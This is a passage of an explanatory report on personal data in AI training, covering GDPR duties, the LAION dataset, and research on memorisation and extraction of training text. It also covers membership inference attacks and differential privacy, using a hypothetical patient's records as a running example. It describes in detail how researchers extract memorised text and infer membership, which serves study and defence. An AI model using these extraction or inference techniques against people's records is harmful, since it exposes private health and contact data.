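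A company that deploys someone else's model has to check whether the developer trained it lawfully. The Board expects the company to ask where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a breach. How thorough the check must be depends on the risk to the people in the training data. A hospital that bought a model trained on patients' notes could not rely on the seller's word alone.

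If the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it, the unlawful training does not affect the lawfulness of later use. Running an anonymous model involves none of the training subjects' personal data, so the GDPR does not apply to that operation. The GDPR still applies to any personal data that users type in, such as Maria's forum posts. The developer has to show that the model meets the Board's test for anonymity. Foresight's developers could not have done this in May 2025 because they had not yet tested for memorisation.

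The Board's reasoning for this rule is that data protection law governs the use of personal data, and an anonymous model no longer contains any. The rule may seem generous to a developer that broke the law and kept a useful model, but regulators can still punish the training itself. They can impose fines and, where proportionate, order the developer to delete the dataset or the model.

### LAION and the charge of data laundering

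In 2022 LAION, a German non-profit, released LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. It recommended the list for research and advised against using it to make finished commercial products. Stability AI, a British company, had supplied some of the computing power. That year it released Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on parts of the list, and charged customers to use it through a website.

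An American artist who goes by the name Lapine searched the collection that year and found photographs of her face. Her doctor had taken them in 2013, and she said she had agreed to their use only in her medical file. She did not know how they had reached the web. LAION held only a link to the photographs, and one of its engineers said the best remedy was to ask the website hosting them to take them down.

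The writer Andy Baio called this kind of arrangement "AI data laundering" in a 2022 essay. He argued that technology companies pay universities and non-profits to collect data and train models, then use the results commercially while avoiding responsibility for how the data was gathered. The research body can claim an exemption that the company could not, and the company can say it did not collect the data.

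Defenders of open datasets reply that if such collections were not public, only the largest companies could afford them and outsiders could not inspect them. LAION-5B supports the second point. Researchers at Stanford University searched it, which they could not have done with a company's private dataset, and reported in December 2023 that it contained links to images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset, then issued a cleaned version in August 2024.

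A German court has also accepted that commercial reuse does not stop a dataset from being research. A photographer sued LAION for copying one of his pictures while it built an earlier part of the collection. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court held that the copyright exception for scientific research covered the copying, partly because LAION published the dataset free of charge, even though companies also used it to train their systems. An appeal court upheld the result in December 2025. These rulings concern copyright and do not decide whether anyone could lawfully use the personal data in the pictures.

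The defence of openness is a good reason to let researchers collect and study such data, but a weaker reason to let a company build a product from it on research terms. Under the Board's draft, the company would instead need its own legal basis, as if it had scraped the web itself. But LAION-5B was free to download, so nobody checked what users wanted it for.

### Keeping the model in or letting it out

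NHS England kept both the patient data and Foresight inside its secure environment, so when doctors objected, it could stop all work on the model within weeks. Stability AI had published Stable Diffusion's weights, so people kept running copies after LAION withdrew the dataset. Anyone can also try to extract training data from a released model as many times as they like without the developer knowing.

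The main drawbacks of keeping a model inside the environment are secrecy and delay. People outside cannot check claims about Foresight's accuracy or test it for memorisation, and they depend on NHS England to let the results out. medConfidential complains in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that the developers and ministers publicised the model's promise before anyone had released a result. It proposes that researchers test models inside the environment and take out only what they learn, for example that a certain drug works better for certain patients. Doctors can read and dispute such a finding, but they cannot easily tell whether a model of several gigabytes contains patients' records.

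That proposal suits research whose product is a finding, but not a model valued mainly for its predictions about new patients, because a summary of what the model has learned cannot make those predictions. The NHS could instead run such a model on its own computers and let hospitals send it questions. The NHS would keep control of the weights and could still withdraw the service, but hospital staff would see the model's answers, which might contain something it had memorised.

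## Memorised personal data and how often it comes out

A hospital that sends questions to a model trained on patients' notes needs to know how often the answers will contain part of someone's record. That depends on whether training stored that text in the model's weights and how likely the model is to reproduce it in response to ordinary prompts. Researchers know a good deal about why models store text, but they have less often measured what comes out in ordinary use, and some of the evidence about personal data has proved weaker than it looked.

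### Why models memorise

Repetition is the best-established cause of memorisation. Training reinforces a passage each time it appears, even if the copies are not identical. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, added invented 100-token passages and altered copies of them to the training text of four small models. A copy with 10 tokens replaced contributed 60% to 65% as much to memorisation as an exact copy, and one with half its tokens replaced contributed 13% to 19%. Shared words mattered much more than shared meaning. If Maria's doctor carried the line about her diagnosis from one note to the next with small changes, each version would reinforce the others, and software that removes only exact duplicates would miss them.

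Models also memorise some text that appears only once, because nothing else in the training data helps to predict it. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues showed this in *TRAP* (2026) with invented job applicants who each had a portal number. When the number followed from the applicant's other details by a simple rule, the model learned the rule and memorised almost none of the numbers. When the rule was too hard to learn, the model memorised the numbers and tied each one to the applicant's name. The date of Maria's diagnosis is like those harder numbers, because no other patient's notes help to predict it.

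Developers usually hold back some data and stop training when the model's predictions on that data no longer improve. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that this prevented much of the memorisation, but protected rare details least. In one experiment, 20 of 2,000 training examples contained a random number that the model could only memorise. Training on those 20 alone would have stopped after a single pass. But the model kept learning something useful from the other 1,980, so training continued, and by the end it had memorised the 20 numbers almost perfectly. A name in a clinical note is much like those numbers, because the model can't work it out from the other notes and can only memorise it.

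Larger models generally memorise more. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, tested two versions of Meditron, a medical model, on clinical guidelines from its training data. Given the first 50 tokens of a guideline, the version with 7 billion parameters reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens of the original in 10.5% of tests, and the version with 70 billion did so in 21.8%. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues studied fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset, and found no consistent effect of size if training stopped at the right moment. Memorisation rose when each training step changed the weights more, and when the dataset was smaller, since each record then received a larger share of the training. A dataset of several thousand patients, like the one Maria's group used, is small by these standards.

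### What counts as extraction

Memorised text is extractable if some prompt gets the model to output it. In their 2021 study of GPT-2, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues added a measure of rarity, calling a string k-eidetic memorised if it is extractable and appears in at most k training examples. The sentence that links Maria's name to her diagnosis appears in one note, so if a model can output it, k is 1. The words "multiple sclerosis" appear in thousands of documents, and a model does not expose anyone by outputting those words alone.

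The GPT-2 study and later ones, including a 2023 study of a commercial chatbot, showed that memorised data could be extracted, but not how often an ordinary user would come across someone's data.

A match between a model's output and its training data does not prove that the model memorised the text. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in which a user types "Repeat after me" followed by a sentence from the training data, and the model repeats it as it would any other sentence. Some published methods have a less obvious version of the same flaw. One treats a text as memorised if a prompt shorter than the text can make the model produce it. Such a prompt made Llama 2 produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but Cooper and colleagues also found one that produced something the basketball player Jalen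 Brunson said in 2026, years after the model was trained.

They propose a matched comparison instead. The researcher collects passages from the training data and similar passages that the model cannot have seen, such as Wikipedia entries written after its training ended. She gives the model the opening of each passage and measures the probability it assigns to the real continuation. The unseen passages show how well the model can predict such text without having memorised it. For any one training passage, she then computes

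(1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (1 + number of unseen passages).

A small result means that ordinary prediction rarely does so well. With 5,000 unseen passages the smallest possible result is 1/5,001, or about 0.02%.

Comparing training passages with unseen ones matters most for short continuations. OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.5% of the Wikipedia passages in its training data and 1.8% of unseen passages, so prediction alone could account for about a quarter of the apparent extraction. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, which suggests that nearly all of the longer matches came from memorisation.

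This test is hard to apply to personal data, most of which is short. A phone number takes up a few tokens and a diagnosis may be two words. If a model completes Maria's note with "multiple sclerosis", a researcher would have to check how readily it gives the same diagnosis to patients of the same clinic whose notes it never saw. In a neurology clinic it might do so often. The test also can't rule out memorisation, because a passage that scores no higher than the unseen ones may still be in the weights, and a different prompt could extract it.

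### From one attempt to many

Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose that a single answer has probability p of disclosing a particular fact. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail to disclose it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one disclosure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

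If the probability p that the model discloses the fact in one answer is 0.001, the risk of at least one disclosure is about 10% over 100 answers, 63% over 1,000 and 95% over 3,000. A developer who tries the prompt 100 times before release would therefore miss the problem nine times out of ten, and a service with many users could then disclose the fact within days. If the model always picks the most probable word, repeating the prompt makes no difference because the answer is the same every time.

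At the other extreme, some memorised text will never come out in practice. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, with a later book by the same author. By that comparison, the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel. But only 12.3% of the novel was in passages with a 95% chance of appearing word for word within 100,000 attempts. Someone sending a thousand requests a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of extracting a passage with a probability of 10^−21.

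Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorisation" for text that passes the matched comparison and that a fixed procedure would almost certainly reproduce within a realistic number of attempts. This standard is sensible for a scientific claim but too lenient as a test of privacy. If a public chatbot had a 10% chance of revealing Maria's diagnosis over a year, her note would not count as extractable, but she would still have good reason to object.

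### What comes out in ordinary use

Most studies of memorisation measure whether a model can reproduce training text when someone tries to extract it. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares this capability with propensity, meaning how much training text a model reproduces when nobody is trying to extract any.

The researchers studied three models whose complete training data is public. Comma has 7 billion parameters and was trained on openly licensed English text. DFM Decoder is Comma with further training, mostly on Danish. OLMo 3 has 32 billion parameters and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens, mostly from the web. They built searchable indexes of the training data and checked every output against them, so each match they report is in the data. They checked DFM Decoder against both its English and Danish text, which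 made four pairs of model and dataset, and collected 10,000 outputs per pair for each of five kinds of input.

The easiest measure to interpret is the share of outputs containing at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text, or a little under 40 English words. Shorter matches can easily arise by chance. The test sentences shared runs of 6.5 to 8 tokens with the training data on average, though none of them appeared whole in it.

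| Input | Outputs with a match of at least 50 tokens |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.9% to 41.4% |
| One common word | 6.5% and 10.9% (English data of DFM Decoder and Comma) |
| An everyday sentence | 0.4% to 0.9% |
| A sentence from unseen text close to the training data | 1.4% to 2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0% to 13.6% |

Prompting with ordinary sentences produced far less training text than prompting with prefixes, the openings of training documents. Sentences on subjects close to the training data produced more, but still much less than prefixes.

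In three of the four pairs, the models reproduced about as much without a prompt as they did from prefixes, or more. OLMo 3's rate without a prompt was 41.4% of outputs, more than four times its rate from prefixes. The exception was DFM Decoder on English data, because it mostly writes Danish without a prompt.

Barmina and colleagues summarise each comparison in a propensity score, which is the amount reproduced without an attack divided by the sum of that amount and the amount reproduced from prefixes. A score of 0.5 means the two are equal. On a measure of nearly verbatim overlap, ordinary sentences scored between 0.02 and 0.20. OLMo 3 without a prompt scored 0.74, the only case clearly above 0.5 once they allowed for chance. Because the score is a ratio, a model that memorises hardly anything can score the same as one that memorises a great deal.

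Most of the long passages that the models produced without a prompt were boilerplate. In a sample of 100 outputs from Comma, about half were licences and code. For OLMo 3, 72 of 100 were code or coding exercises, and the Danish matches were mostly formulaic notices from old newspapers. Repetition does not explain all of the reproduction, because 6.6% of Comma's outputs without a prompt contained a long passage that occurs only once in the training data, compared with 5.1% of its outputs from prefixes.

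The study also shows that the risk is uneven across prefixes. If every prefix had a 9% chance of producing a long match, ten attempts would produce at least one match for 61% of prefixes. The measured figure was between 21% and 36%, because some prefixes produced matches repeatedly and most produced none in ten attempts. A model's average rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk for any one person in its training data.

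This study did not count personal data, so it gives no rate at which names or diagnoses come out. It does offer some reassurance about ordinary questions and about people who have the start of a particular document. When given a prefix from a document, the models produced that document's next 50 tokens in only 1% to 2.2% of outputs. Most of the other long matches came from different documents.

But the 50-token measure would miss a disclosure of Maria's name and diagnosis that took far fewer tokens or used different words from the note. The study also covered only base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into a chat assistant. That training could make reproduction more or less common.

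Training a model further on other text does not reliably remove what it has memorised. When prompted with prefixes, Comma reproduced long English passages in 13.6% of its outputs. DFM Decoder, a version of Comma trained on more text, still did so in 11.4%, although a third of that additional text came from the same English collection. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Meditron on exam questions, up to 87% of the memorised passages they tracked remained.

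### Remembered or guessed

Several earlier studies looked directly for personal identifiers in model outputs. A 2022 study found that models disclosed email addresses when given the text that preceded them in the training data, but were worse at supplying an address when given only a name. Two 2023 studies reported that carefully designed prompts increased such disclosures, and that some disclosures continued after developers tried to remove identifiers from the data.

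Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that much of this leakage was guesswork. A model given the name John Smith can suggest john.smith@gmail.com even if the address was not in its training data. They tested three multilingual models on names, email addresses and phone numbers from public web pages in 32 languages. Given the 100 tokens before each item, the largest model (13 billion parameters) correctly completed 527 email addresses (1.1%) and 118 phone numbers (0.2%).

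They then measured how much of each answer was already in the prompt by taking the longest run of characters the two shared and dividing its length by the length of the answer. The overlap averaged 0.90 for email addresses the models got right and 0.50 for those they got wrong. When they counted only cases with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate fell almost to zero in every language. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a nearly identical one in the prompt, such as a fax number that differed by a digit or two. When the models had only a name, about 80% of the email addresses they got right were at common public providers, especially Gmail.

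The study's most persuasive evidence is that, given strong clues in the prompt, the models could also reconstruct contact details for people who were not in the training data. They assigned similar probabilities to details that were in the data and details that were not. This is the kind of comparison Cooper and colleagues ask for, and it supports the view that the models were following patterns.

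Luo and colleagues also asked the models for lists of email addresses and phone numbers without naming anyone. The largest model produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers, a success rate of about 0.3% for each, which they call negligible. Some of the email addresses were generic, beginning "info@". Some of the phone numbers may have been correct by chance, but without a count of how many would match by luck, it is hard to rule out that the model had memorised some of them.

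The study makes a strong case that earlier work overstated the memorisation of contact details, but it does not show that memorisation of personal data is rare in general. Excluding every answer with strong clues also excludes any address that the model had memorised but could also have guessed. The three models are small by current standards, and the tests did not cover fine-tuning. A diagnosis is also less predictable than an email address, because nothing in the spelling of Maria's name suggests multiple sclerosis. The clues in her case would be medical, such as an infusion every six months.

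It might make little difference to Maria whether a stranger learned her diagnosis because a model had memorised it or had guessed it correctly, but leaving her note out of the training data would prevent only the memorisation. A counterfactual test checks whether a disclosure would still be possible without the person's own data. Retraining a large model without each person's data in turn would be far too expensive, so researchers compare people whose data was used in training with similar people whose data was not.

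### Tests on health records

Fine-tuning on patients' notes produced much more memorisation than Luo and colleagues found in models trained on web pages. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to help with diagnosis, using the records of 10,000 inpatients from the Yale New Haven hospital system. They left the identifiers in to see what the model would repeat.

The training raised the share of new cases in which the model's first suggestion was the correct diagnosis from 48.6% to 54.8%. It also made the model more likely to copy its training records. Given the first 50 tokens of a record, the trained model reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens of the rest in 2.3% of tests, while the original model never did. Given 500 tokens, the trained model did so in 28.2% of tests and the original model in 7.2%. The original model had never seen the records but could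 still reproduce some of their standard phrases.

Across 10,000 outputs, the fine-tuned model repeated 3,192 identifiers that also appeared in the corresponding records: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The researchers found these with software and checked each one by hand. They then read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the records and found 30 identifiers that the software had missed, most of them just the patient's sex. They also found 98 other sensitive details, including 19 mentions of alcohol, drug or tobacco use or similar history.

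These alarming numbers do not show how much the model had memorised about patients. Li and colleagues give the count of identifiers only for the fine-tuned model, so it is unclear how many the original model would have guessed or copied from the prompt. The name they give as an example is that of a doctor signing a report, and such names recur across many patients' notes. In *The Model's Language Matters* (2025), which has a similar weakness, Mishra, Boutet and Magnana fine-tuned small models on medical sentences in four languages. Using five-word prompts, they extracted over 8,000 distinct passages in Italian but fewer than 1,000 in English. They used a different starting model for each language and did not count matches with unseen text, so the difference may not be due to language.

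Some health models read codes for diagnoses, drugs and test results instead of written notes. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested one of these, EHRMamba2, in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*. The model was trained on MIMIC-IV, a public database of de-identified American hospital records. They gave it part of a patient's history with any codes for a sensitive condition removed, then counted how often the condition appeared in the future records it generated.

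With only basic facts such as a patient's age, the model never predicted a sensitive condition in more than 30% of those futures, the threshold the researchers had set. With the first 50 codes, it passed the threshold for mental illness in 202 cases, and the prediction was correct in 72% of them. Many of these predictions may be legitimate medical inferences. In one case the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of certain immune cells, as a doctor might. But in another it predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old from little more than a history of falls.

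To test whether a model was remembering an individual patient, Tonekaboni and colleagues changed the patient's age and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. They argue that if a small change in age alters the prediction, the model was probably remembering that patient. But real medical risks also vary with age, so a model that had memorised nobody could still give different answers for different ages.

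Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* by comparing patients in the training data with patients outside it. They trained a model with about 50 million parameters on the coded records of 228,508 patients from the same database. In the first test, the model had to continue patients' histories. When given long openings, it predicted the next 100 codes only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more accurately for patients it had trained on than for the others.

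The second test concerned depression. For each of 300 patients in the training data with that diagnosis, the researchers gave the model the shortest opening that matched nobody else in the data and sampled 20 continuations. Depression appeared in 16.4% of these continuations and in 16.8% of those for 300 similar patients who were not in the training data. Without this comparison, a researcher might have reported hundreds of leaked diagnoses.

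For the third test, the researchers trained a second copy of the model after adding a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record. Medical knowledge couldn't help predict the label, so the model could beat chance only by remembering the patient. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for unseen ones. The model had retained a little about its training patients as a group, but not enough to recover any one patient's label reliably. When they deliberately overtrained a model on just 1,000 patients, it scored 1.000, which confirms that the test can detect strong memorisation.

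This is the best-controlled evidence so far, and it is encouraging for Foresight, which reads coded histories in a similar way and had data on far more patients. The results may not hold for Foresight, though, because they could differ for a model of another size or with other training. Stibbe and colleagues also warn that an average can hide a few patients whose records are much easier to recover.

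It is weaker evidence about the model that Maria's group built. The group trained on written notes from several thousand patients, with at least one full name left in. All three of these make its model more like the one trained at Yale. The group could test whether the model had memorised her note by measuring how much probability it gives to her name and diagnosis after the note's opening words, then taking the same measurement on notes from patients at the same hospital who were never in the dataset and comparing the two.

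## Telling whether someone's data was used in training

The research group knows which notes it used in training, so it can compare Maria's note with notes it never used. An outsider doesn't know this and has to infer from the model's behaviour whether her note was in the dataset.

Knowing that someone's record was in a model's training data can reveal something sensitive about them, depending on whose records the dataset holds. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Shokri and colleagues give the example of a model that finds the right dose of a medicine for one disease. Anyone whose record was used to train it probably has the disease. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (2026), Knolle and colleagues describe a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer, so being in its training data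 means having cancer. They add that membership may reveal nothing harmful if the records come from the general population.

Learning that Maria's record was in the hospital's dataset would also reveal that she was a patient there and that her first drug had failed. But if one of her gardening posts were found in a collection of trillions of words, that would reveal almost nothing beyond what was in the post.

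### The membership game

Researchers define membership inference as a game. A referee takes a dataset and one extra record, such as Maria's note, and tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the referee trains a model on the dataset and the note, and if it lands tails, on the dataset alone. The referee then gives the model and the note to a guesser, who has to say how the coin landed.

The guesser may know everything else about the training, including all the other records. He would be right half the time by luck, so any further success must come from that one note's effect on the model. The game therefore lets researchers score the counterfactual test. To avoid retraining for every record, they usually test many records at once, and the guesser has to separate those that were in the training data (members) from those that were not (non-members).

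The simplest method uses the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts a text. For a text of T tokens,

loss = −(1/T) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T),

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A low loss means that the model predicted the text well, and the guesser calls the text a member if its loss falls below some threshold.

But some texts are easy for any language model to predict. A stock phrase such as "the patient tolerated the procedure well" has a low loss whether or not the model has seen the note it came from, and a list of rare drug names has a high one. The guesser can correct for this by taking the loss of a reference model, trained on similar data without the note, and subtracting the target model's loss. The difference is close to zero if both models predict the note well. If only the target model does, that is some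 evidence that it trained on the note.

The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, is a stronger version that needs many reference models. The guesser trains some with the note and some without it, records each model's loss on the note, and checks which group the target model's loss resembles more. This takes a great deal of computing power, so most tests of language models use less demanding corrections, such as dividing the loss by the text's compressed size.

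### Counting false alarms

Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

An average like this can hide serious harm. A test that identifies one member in a hundred with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else would have an AUC barely above 0.5, but the people it identified would be fully exposed. A test can also have a fairly good AUC and still be useless as evidence that a particular person's data was used, because too many of its most confident answers are wrong.

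For that reason, researchers also report the true-positive rate, which is the share of members that the test flags, together with the false-positive rate, which is the share of non-members that it flags by mistake. The useful measure is how many members a test can find while wrongly flagging very few non-members.

Take a test with a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and 100,000 people of whom 1%, or 1,000, were in the training data. The test flags 50 of those 1,000. It also flags 99 of the other 99,000. A flagged person was therefore in the data with probability 50/149, or about 34%. The same calculation in odds is

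posterior odds = prior odds × (true-positive rate / false-positive rate) = 1/99 × 50 ≈ 0.51.

The prior is what the guesser believed before the test, and the posterior is what he should believe after a positive result. If the false-positive rate were 1%, the posterior would be less than 5%. A negative result should barely change his belief in either case, since the test misses 95% of members.

What the guesser already knows matters as much as the test. Maria's former partner has a copy of her 2019 note and knows she was a patient at the hospital. If half the hospital's multiple sclerosis patients had a first drug that failed, his prior is 50%, and a positive result from the same test raises it to 98%.

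### Results on language models

In early tests on large language models, several methods reached AUCs above 0.7, but a method could score well on these test sets by recognising recent topics, because the members (text in the training data) were older than the non-members. WikiMIA, for example, a test set released in 2023, used Wikipedia text from before 2017 as members and text from after 2023 as non-members.

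In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested five methods on Pythia, a family of models with up to 12 billion parameters, whose public training data came with a separate test portion. To remove the difference in age, they took members from the training portion and non-members from the test portion. No method exceeded an AUC of 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code. When they replaced the Wikipedia non-members with articles written from August 2023 onwards, the best result for the largest model rose from 0.58 to 0.80. They could not recreate the earlier experiments exactly, so they did not attribute all of the earlier success to age.

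They offered two explanations for the poor scores. A large model sees most of its training text about once, so each passage affects the model only slightly. Unseen text also overlaps with the training data. On average, over 30% of the seven-word sequences in the unseen Wikipedia passages appeared somewhere in it. The tests were also so sensitive to small edits that replacing a single token of a training passage at random made them class it as unseen nearly every time, though almost all its information was still there.

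Other researchers found that classifiers that never use the model could beat the published methods on eight test sets. In *Leak It*, Maricato (2026) repeated the check on WikiMIA with a program based only on which words a text contains. The program reached an AUC of 0.97, so a high score on WikiMIA is very weak evidence about any model.

These methods might have failed only because they were weak. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025) trained over 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and ran LiRA with 128 of them at a time. When the target model was trained on a suitable amount of text in a single pass, as is common in practice, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70. Larger models were not consistently easier to attack.

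For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.57 after one pass through the data to 0.80 after ten. Fine-tuning often makes several passes over small datasets, so Maria's group has reason to expect more exposure than these single-pass results suggest.

Hayes and colleagues also found that retraining the model with the data in a different order could change the attack's result for many records. Among the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be members, 713 were members. Even for the most extractable of these 713, someone would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of seeing it, so an attack can detect that a model was trained on a text even when the model is unlikely to reproduce it.

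Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came closest to playing the membership game on a real model. They reran the last stage of main training for the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. They paired 7,814 documents with others of similar type, length and difficulty, and chose at random which of each pair to insert. They used the developer's own run as the reference. It had the same data in the same order apart from the insertions, so it was a closer reference than any real attacker would have.

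In pairs of new documents, one of which had been inserted once into the training data, the inserted document showed the larger gain in probability 85.4% of the time. But a single threshold for all documents caught only 3.8% of those used in training, at a false-positive rate of 1%. At those rates, if half the candidate documents had been used in training, 79% of the flagged documents would be correctly flagged. That share would fall to 17% if 5% of the candidates had been used, and to below 1% if 0.2% had been.

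Results varied widely around the average. With a separate threshold for each source, the test detected 52% of short question-and-answer posts but 5.5% of scientific papers. It detected 79% of papers inserted eight times, although that figure rests on only about 100 pairs. Training the model to act as a chat assistant left 89% of the average effect, so developers cannot rely on that later training to remove the evidence.

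*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 detection methods on texts matched for quality, date and vocabulary where possible. The highest AUC was 0.68, and the simple correction by compressed size was among the best methods. Sets of maths problems were far easier to detect than ordinary web pages. None of the matched test sets contains patients' notes, so we cannot tell from these results how exposed Maria is.

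The evidence from health models is thinner. Tonekaboni and colleagues found no clear separation between members and non-members in EHRMamba2's internal representation of patients' histories, even with 1,024 codes per patient. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025), a preliminary study of a model that answers clinical questions, found a small but measurable difference between the two groups.

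### From membership to a particular fact

Someone trying to extract a phone number usually gets several candidates and doesn't know which is real. Membership tests can help them choose. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) measured how much these tests help. They gave a model the first half of each of 1,000 training passages, had it write 20 possible second halves, and used eleven scores to pick the most likely one.

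With the best method of generating candidates, ranking them by plain probability put the exact original first for 50.8% of passages. The best of the more elaborate scoring methods reached 51.0%. About half of the top choices were therefore wrong, even though the test passages had been selected to be fairly easy to extract. A second step, in which the attacker rejects low-scoring answers, helped more. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best scoring method kept 41% of the correct answers.

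Fine-tuning produced more worrying results. Al Sahili and colleagues fine-tuned two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on emails from the energy company Enron, including 2,000 that contained a phone number. Given the text before a number, the models completed the number correctly in 33.5% and 44.8% of cases when it had appeared in one training example, and in 73.6% and 94.4% when it had been repeated five times. The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.91, so an attacker would have a fair idea of which were correct. The researchers did not measure how many numbers the models could complete before fine-tuning, and some may have been guessable or learned in earlier training.

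Maricato tested whether a model that had not been fine-tuned would leak individuals' personal data. He took 500 documents from Pythia's training data, each with an email address or phone number, gave the model the text just before it and sampled 32 continuations. He counted a leak only if the model produced the exact address or number and did not produce it after text from a different document. The 6.9-billion-parameter version leaked 83 of the 500, or 16.6%. The rate was 35.8% when the preceding text was code or similar material and 12.1% when it was prose.

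On a properly matched test set, the same sampling technique could not distinguish members from non-members significantly better than a program that used only the texts. Maricato concludes that privacy audits should report how many individual documents leak, not just an average AUC.

That advice is sound, but the 16.6% probably includes some guesses. Testing with text from another document shows whether the model produces an address whatever text it is given, but not whether it could guess the address from a name or company in the original text, which is how Luo and colleagues explained many apparent leaks. Running the same test on documents the model had never seen would help separate guesses from leaks.

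### A limit on what anyone can learn

All these experiments measure particular methods, and someone may invent a better one. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, instead limits every possible method at once. It is a property of the training procedure, which must include some randomness. Take any two datasets that differ only in one record, and call them D and D′. The procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

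Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S].

Here e is about 2.718 and ε (epsilon) is a number the developer chooses. The smaller ε is, the less any one record can change the probability that training produces a particular model. To achieve this, developers limit each record's influence during training and add random noise.

The definition leads directly to a limit on the membership game. By Bayes' rule, a guesser who examines a model should multiply his prior odds by the probability of getting that model with the record, divided by the probability of getting it without. Differential privacy keeps that ratio at or below e^ε, so

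posterior odds ≤ e^ε × prior odds.

With ε = 1, a guesser's 1% suspicion can rise to at most about 2.7%, because prior odds of 1/99 can grow to at most 2.718/99. This limit holds regardless of the guesser's computing power or other knowledge, since the prior already includes that knowledge.

| ε | Most that the odds can grow | Highest posterior from a 1% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 1.1% |
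| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 times | 17% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 97% |

The test in the earlier example multiplied the odds by 50, which would be impossible against a model with ε below about 3.9. At ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no test could find more than 0.27% of members. At ε = 8, the guarantee alone would give Maria little assurance, although real attacks are usually much less accurate than the limit allows. Practical systems tend to use a slightly weaker definition, which adds a small allowance, δ (delta), to the right-hand side of the inequality.

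The strength of the guarantee depends on what counts as one record. If the dataset holds five of Maria's notes and the guarantee covers each note separately with ε = 1, the odds that she is in the dataset could rise by a factor of up to e⁵, or about 148. A 1% suspicion could then become 60%. A hospital that wants to protect patients needs a guarantee that covers all of each patient's data together.

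Differential privacy guarantees that the model would be almost as likely to reveal Maria's diagnosis if her record had been left out of the training data, though someone could still work out the diagnosis.

### Proving that a model used your data

Maria might want to run the test herself if she had objected to the research use of her notes and suspected that the group trained on them anyway. A forum owner who had forbidden scraping, or a novelist who had never licensed her books, would have a similar reason. All three would need the same evidence as a snooping ex-partner and face the same error rates. A test that catches 3.8% of members would miss almost every justified complaint about a single document. If 1,000 people whose data was not used in training each ran it at a 1% false-positive rate, about ten would get a result that wrongly supported an accusation.

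Training on a collection is much easier to prove than training on a single document, because weak evidence from many documents adds up. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argued in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that the tests work on language models only when they combine many documents. With their near-perfect reference, Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. They needed 14 pairs with a second official run that used the same data in a different order, and 87 with the published version of the model from before the final stage, which outsiders can obtain.

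One person's hundreds of forum posts count as a collection for this purpose. Maria therefore has a better chance of proving that a company used her gardening posts than that the research group used one note. A stranger trying to learn whether her posts are in the data has the same advantage.

The hard part is finding comparison texts that the model has certainly not seen. Adding scientific papers to the training data made the model better at predicting other papers, including ones it had never seen. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unseen papers with question-and-answer posts, the test wrongly classified the papers as training data over 99.9% of the time. More papers would not have helped, because the error came from comparing papers with posts. If Maria compared her old posts with ones she wrote after the model's release, she would repeat WikiMIA's mistake.

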